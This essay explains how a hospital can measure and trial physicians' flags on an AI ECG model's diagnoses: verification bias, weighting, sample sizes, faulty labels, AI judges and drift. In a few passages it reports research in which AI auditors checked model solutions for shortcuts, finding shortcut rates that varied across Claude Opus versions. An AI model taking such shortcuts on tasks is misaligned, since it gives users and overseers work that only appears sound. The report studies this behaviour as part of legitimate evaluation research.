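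During the silent run, the physicians record their flags, but diagnoses follow the usual process. Hospitals already test AI systems this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service that began in "shadow mode", with the software's output hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor AI, cites earlier work that found no formal guidance for silent evaluations in healthcare.

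The physicians should also record a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and a cardiologist should review the flagged diagnoses and note which ones she would change. Once the hospital knows the true diagnoses, it can use her notes to estimate R, D and the precision of the flags. If a physician notices a danger to a patient, she should act on it as she normally would and record that she did.

### Checking diagnoses that nobody flagged

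Suppose the silent run covers 10,000 diagnoses, of which 4% are wrong. The physicians flag half of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong diagnosis | Correct diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 960 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,640 | 8,840 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The hospital doesn't know these numbers yet. Establishing a patient's true diagnosis may take an ultrasound scan of the heart, so the hospital might scan only the patients whose diagnoses a physician flagged. It would then learn that 200 of the 1,160 flags were right, a precision of 17%, but not how many errors the physicians had missed. Their sensitivity would be 91% if they had missed 20 errors and 9% if they had missed 2,000.

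Verification bias arises when a test's result influences whose true condition gets checked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking more of the selected cases can't solve this problem. They study filters that choose which documents people will review, and show that labels from the chosen documents alone can't set any useful limit on how many relevant ones the filter missed, so someone has to sample the rest.

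The hospital therefore draws 300 of the 8,840 unflagged diagnoses at random, checks them and finds 7 errors. It has now checked every flagged diagnosis but only one in 29.5 of the others, so each unflagged diagnosis in the sample has to stand for 29.5:

estimated missed errors = 7 × 8,840 / 300 = 206

estimated sensitivity = 200 / (200 + 206) = 49%

Simply pooling the 1,460 checked diagnoses would give badly wrong answers.

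| | Without weights | With weights | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 49% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 77% | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 4.9 | 5 |

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a similar example from medicine in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients, and doctors take biopsies from 75 of these and from 40 of the other 400. If we count only the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers and to give a false alarm in 42% of patients without cancer. When the biopsied patients are weighted to represent all 500, the estimates fall to 57% and 9%.

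Weighting works only if nothing else about a case affected whether someone checked it. Arifin and Yusof (2025) list this "missing-at-random" assumption for the correction methods they compare in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. A computer should choose which unflagged diagnoses to scan, because physicians would probably pick the doubtful ones, and the hospital would then overestimate how many errors the physicians had missed.

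### How many diagnoses to check

The 49% sensitivity estimate is close to the truth but very uncertain, because it depends on just 7 errors. A standard 95% interval for the share of unflagged diagnoses that are wrong is 1.1% to 4.7%, or about 100 to 419 missed errors. The sensitivity could therefore be between 32% and 67%. (An exact binomial interval gives 32% to 71%.) The false-alarm rate barely changes across this range, so the likelihood ratio could be between about 3 and 7.

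When the hospital has checked every flag, a rough margin of error for sensitivity is

2 × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / √k

where k is the number of errors it finds in the unflagged sample. With 7 errors, the margin is 19 percentage points. To reduce it to 10 points, the hospital would need to find about 25 errors, which means checking roughly 1,100 unflagged diagnoses. A margin of 5 points would take about 100 errors and 4,400 checks.

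When a sample contains only a few errors, the result can look much better than it is. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer among the 40 biopsies instead of two raises the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. An overseer who finds no missed errors should therefore report an upper limit on how many there could be. To rule out 50 or more missed errors among 8,840 unflagged diagnoses with 95% confidence, the overseer would need to check about 530 of them (3 × 8,840 / 50) and find no errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that with any method, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of unflagged cases divided by the number of misses to rule out.

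A hospital that doesn't want to fix the sample size in advance can check cases one at a time and stop when the interval is narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) does this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the auditor looks at the data. Ordinary intervals are unsuitable because they are accurate only for a single look. The paper's method also checks more cases from the groups whose results vary most, while keeping some random sampling throughout.

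The hospital can use flagged diagnoses alone to tell whether acting on flags does more good than harm, because precision, R and D all describe those diagnoses. It needs the unflagged sample to know how many errors remain, to compare this rule with another, or to predict how the rule will perform if the model's error rate changes.

### Labels that are wrong

All of these calculations assume the check is correct, and that assumption can be badly wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that had originally been marked wrong on several physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 supposed failures were due to errors in the question, the reference answer or the grading, and only four were real mistakes by the model.

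One question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and offered three times to choose from, but gave no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to determine the answer. The answer in the key was 33 nanoseconds. An overseer would probably flag an explanation that chose none of the options, and her flag would count as a success when scored against the key. In another case, the grading program rejected P / (3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6 P / 18.

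Ren and colleagues found this problem in a test of flags for suspicious reasoning. About 3% of their sampled questions were defective, and two of them directly caused false flags because the model reasoned strangely while trying to solve an impossible problem.

Faulty labels can make a flag look better or worse than it is. If the hospital's reference test wrongly rejects 2% of correct diagnoses at random, the apparent likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 3.7, because most of the diagnoses it wrongly rejects are unflagged. But if the test makes mistakes only where explanations look odd, the flag looks better than it is. For example, if the test wrongly rejects 10% of the correct diagnoses that physicians flagged and no others, the apparent precision rises from 17% to 26%, and the apparent likelihood ratio from 5 to 6.6.

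To avoid this, the people who establish the true diagnosis shouldn't know whether a physician flagged the case, and preferably shouldn't see the model's explanation either. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) hid the AI's labels and rationales from the human who audited them. The reviewers who checked these benchmarks for Ansari and colleagues did see an AI's preliminary review, which may have influenced some of their verdicts.

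The hospital should also use the same check for flagged and unflagged diagnoses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when researchers check positive results with a better reference test than they use for negative ones. It cites a study of a lung scan in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the reference test, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74.

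Two people should label at least some of the cases. In the physics study, two reviewers examined 196 questions and agreed on the cause of the failure for 71%, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault. Only 22, or 11% of all the questions, were about whether the model was at fault. The study didn't re-examine answers that the graders had accepted on these benchmarks, so we can't tell from it how many wrong answers they accepted. The hospital should recheck some of the diagnoses marked correct by its reference test as well as some marked wrong.

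### Using an AI judge for the labels

An AI judge could label thousands of diagnoses cheaply, but the hospital can't take its verdicts at face value. Suppose a judge detects 80% of wrong diagnoses and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. It would reject about 6.7% of the hospital's unflagged diagnoses, although only 2.3% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this, which here becomes

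true error rate = (share rejected − judge's false-alarm rate) / (judge's sensitivity − judge's false-alarm rate)

This gives (6.7% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2.3%. However, a small error in the judge's false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the real rate were 6% and the hospital still used 5%, it would estimate that 3.6% of the unflagged diagnoses were wrong and that its physicians had a sensitivity of 39% instead of 50%.

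The hospital would need human labels to measure the judge's error rates, and this can take more labels than the judge saves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. It compared the number of human labels needed to correct for the judge's errors with the number needed to estimate the model's accuracy from a simple random sample. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairings, even assuming its decisions were free and unlimited. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

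A judge's error rates can also change with the model it judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large had a gap of 0.38 between its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on one model's biology answers, but only 0.09 on another's. Applying the judge's error rates from one model to both could make the less accurate model appear clearly better. A hospital that changes its ECG model would need to measure its judge's error rates again.

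### Choosing a cutoff and calculating honest intervals

If the hospital tries ten cutoffs for the suspicion score and reports the best one, part of the apparent success will be luck. It should choose the cutoff on one set of labelled cases and measure how well that cutoff performs on a second set, used only once. Ren and colleagues did this with their 300 expert labels. They refined their AI panel on 180 solutions, where it agreed with the experts 75.7% of the time, and tested it on the other 120, where it agreed 75.0% of the time.

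They had also chosen the 300 solutions based on the first auditor's flags, taking 107 that it had flagged and 193 that it hadn't. To estimate how common shortcuts were in the full collection, they measured the share of shortcuts in each group and weighted it by that group's size in the collection. For physics solutions from the three strongest models, this raised the estimate from about 13% to about 22%. The panel's reported sensitivity of 61% isn't weighted this way and is probably too high, since the sample contained an unusually large share of the shortcuts that an AI auditor could detect.

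Related cases should stay together when the hospital divides its data. If one patient's recordings appear in both sets, the second set is not a fresh test. Related cases also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. A rough correction is

effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of cases per patient and r is the correlation between their results. If the 300 unflagged recordings came from 100 patients with three each, and r were 0.5, they would be worth only 150 independent recordings. The margin of error for sensitivity would grow from 19 points to about 27.

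A method called the bootstrap can account for this without a special formula. Thousands of times, a computer draws patients at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the sensitivity from all their recordings. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fiedler recommends resampling whichever unit matches the design of the evaluation, which here is the patient, not the recording.

Results also vary between physicians. If five physicians produced the flags, 10,000 diagnoses can give a precise estimate of how those five perform but a poor estimate of how another physician would perform. The hospital should report each physician's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, because an average sensitivity of 50% could come from five similar physicians or from some at 20% and others at 80%. In the second case, the same rule would work very differently depending on who was on duty.

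### Comparing the flag with simpler warning signs

A flag that beats chance may still be a waste of time if the hospital has a better way to choose cases for review. The fairest comparison uses the same number of reviews for each method. If cardiologists reviewed 1,160 diagnoses chosen at random, they would see about 46 errors, compared with 200 among the 1,160 flagged diagnoses. But the 1,160 diagnoses with the lowest confidence scores might contain 220 errors.

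The flags could still help if they caught errors that the confidence list missed. Suppose 500 diagnoses appear on both lists and contain 150 of the errors. The flags then add 660 diagnoses with 50 errors, so only 7.6% of the additional reviews would find an error. The hospital should compare this with reviewing the next 660 diagnoses on the confidence list. If those contain 30 errors, the flags are worth adding, but if they contain 60, the cardiologists should keep working down the confidence list instead.

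To make the same comparison with disagreement between models, the hospital can run a second model and review the cases where the diagnoses differ. It can also fit a formula that predicts errors from confidence and disagreement, then check whether adding the flag improves the predictions on new cases. The chest X-ray study that did this with heatmaps found almost no improvement.

### A cutoff with a statistical guarantee

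*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use the same set of labelled cases both to choose a cutoff and to guarantee a limit on errors. One of its examples is a classifier that answers only when it is confident enough. The same procedure works for a physician who accepts only explanations that seem plausible enough.

Suppose the hospital wants at most 3% of accepted diagnoses to be wrong, with 95% confidence. It labels a random sample of 2,000 diagnoses and, before looking at the results, lists the cutoffs from strictest to most lenient. For each cutoff, it calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 3%. It starts with the strictest and continues down the list until a p-value exceeds 0.05. The numbers below are invented.

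| Accept if the suspicion score is at most | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 14 | 1.6% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 29 | 2.1% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 44 | 2.6% | 0.18 |

The hospital chooses a cutoff of 2. A cutoff of 3 also has an observed error rate below 3%, but this could easily be luck. The hospital must stop at the first failure, even if a later cutoff would pass. Because of this rule, the probability that it chooses a cutoff whose true error rate exceeds 3% is at most 5%, without further adjustment for having tested several cutoffs.

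The guarantee assumes that the labels are right, that the labelled cases are independent of one another, and that future cases come from the same source. Several recordings from one patient would violate the second assumption, and a new model or a different mix of patients would violate the third. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its explanations are faithful. The limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted diagnoses, so the rate for one group of patients could be much higher.

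Passing doesn't show that the explanations were useful, either. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, a physician who accepted everything would pass with enough labelled cases. And the guarantee covers only the diagnoses that physicians accept, so the hospital still has to find out whether reviewing the others improves them.

### Testing whether the rule improves results

An override rule can predict well without improving decisions. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run can test an AI system's diagnostic performance on new cases but can't directly show that the system reduces pathologists' workload. A silent run of an override rule has the same limit, because physicians may flag more cautiously when their flags have consequences, and a cardiologist may be less careful with her hundredth false alarm than with her first.

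Net benefit is a way to include the costs. If missing an error is k times as harmful as an unnecessary review, then

net benefit = (wrong diagnoses flagged − correct diagnoses flagged / k) / all diagnoses

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains the same trade-off with a threshold. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer exceeds 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. The hospital's flags have a precision of 17%, which is below that threshold, so at k = 4 their net benefit is negative, at (200 − 240) / 10,000 = −0.004. At k = 10, their net benefit is (200 − 96) / 10,000 = +0.010, compared with −0.056 for reviewing every diagnosis and 0 for reviewing none.

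This formula assumes that every error sent for review gets fixed. Suppose instead that the cardiologist corrects half of the wrong diagnoses she reviews and spoils 2% of the correct ones, as in the invented second review in an earlier section. She would correct 100 diagnoses and spoil 19, a net gain of 81 from 1,160 reviews. If correcting a diagnosis is worth 10 reviews and spoiling one does equal harm, that gain is worth only 810 reviews, so the rule does more harm than good even though the formula gives it a positive net benefit at k = 10. It breaks even only when a corrected diagnosis is worth about 14 reviews.

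The best test is a randomized trial. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends running a silent study first, then comparing clinicians working with and without the AI, including their decisions, review time and serious errors. In a trial of an override rule, both groups would use the AI, but only one would use the rule.

If the hospital randomly assigned all diagnoses to the rule or to ordinary practice, it would expect error rates of 3.2% with the rule and 4.0% without it. Detecting that difference would take about 8,300 diagnoses in each group. A more efficient trial would let physicians flag diagnoses as usual and have a computer randomly choose which flagged diagnoses go to the cardiologist. The review should reduce the error rate among flagged diagnoses from 17% to 10%, and detecting that difference would take only about 380 flagged diagnoses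 in each group. Both sample sizes assume an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

The smaller trial measures only what happens after a flag, so it would miss side effects such as physicians becoming less careful with explanations that look fine. To detect those, the hospital could randomize whole shifts or physicians, though this would require a larger trial. The hospital should count the AI errors that physicians accept separately from the correct diagnoses they reject, because physicians can agree with the AI more often without judging its answers any better.

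The effect of an override rule is hard to predict from other people's trials. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Attempts to encourage such reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who may respond differently from physicians.

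### Watching for drift and deciding when to stop

A rule that passes its trial can still fail later. The easiest warning sign to monitor is a change in how often physicians raise flags, because it requires no labels. If the hospital handles 1,000 diagnoses a month, it should expect about 116 flags, and random variation will usually put the count between 96 and 136. A month with 180 flags needs an explanation, which could be a change in the model, the patients or the physicians.

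Two small tests can help find the cause. The hospital can mix some old explanations into each month's work. If physicians now flag ones they used to accept, their standards have changed. The hospital can also rerun the model on a fixed set of old recordings. A sudden change in the diagnoses or explanations may mean that the supplier has updated the model.

The flags can also become useless while the flag rate stays the same, so the hospital has to keep checking a random sample of both flagged and unflagged diagnoses. It should label the model's original diagnosis as right or wrong, not any replacement from the cardiologist. If treatment after an override makes it impossible to know whether the model was right, the hospital can keep leaving a small random share of flagged cases to ordinary practice, provided this is safe for the patients.

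A model update calls for a new silent run, even if the new model is supposed to be better. Ren and colleagues tested four successive versions of Claude Opus on the same questions. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 50% to 43% and then 20%, but rose to 35% in the newest version, which was also less accurate than the one before. For tests of people who work with AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly requires testers to measure again how well the AI does without human skill whenever they change the model or the wording of a task.

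The hospital should write its stopping rule before the trial begins, when nobody has a stake in the result. Clinical AI Beyond Development found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire AI models, so the hospital will probably have to design its own rule. If it is willing to do up to 20 reviews for each additional correct diagnosis, it needs a net gain of at least 5 correct diagnoses per 100 reviews. The net gain in the example is 7. The hospital could suspend the override rule as soon as a confidence sequence for this figure lies entirely below 5, or immediately if an override seriously harms a patient.

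The hospital might also have to suspend the rule if the model improves. At a 1% error rate, as in the earlier example of a second review, about 1,000 reviews would add only five correct diagnoses.
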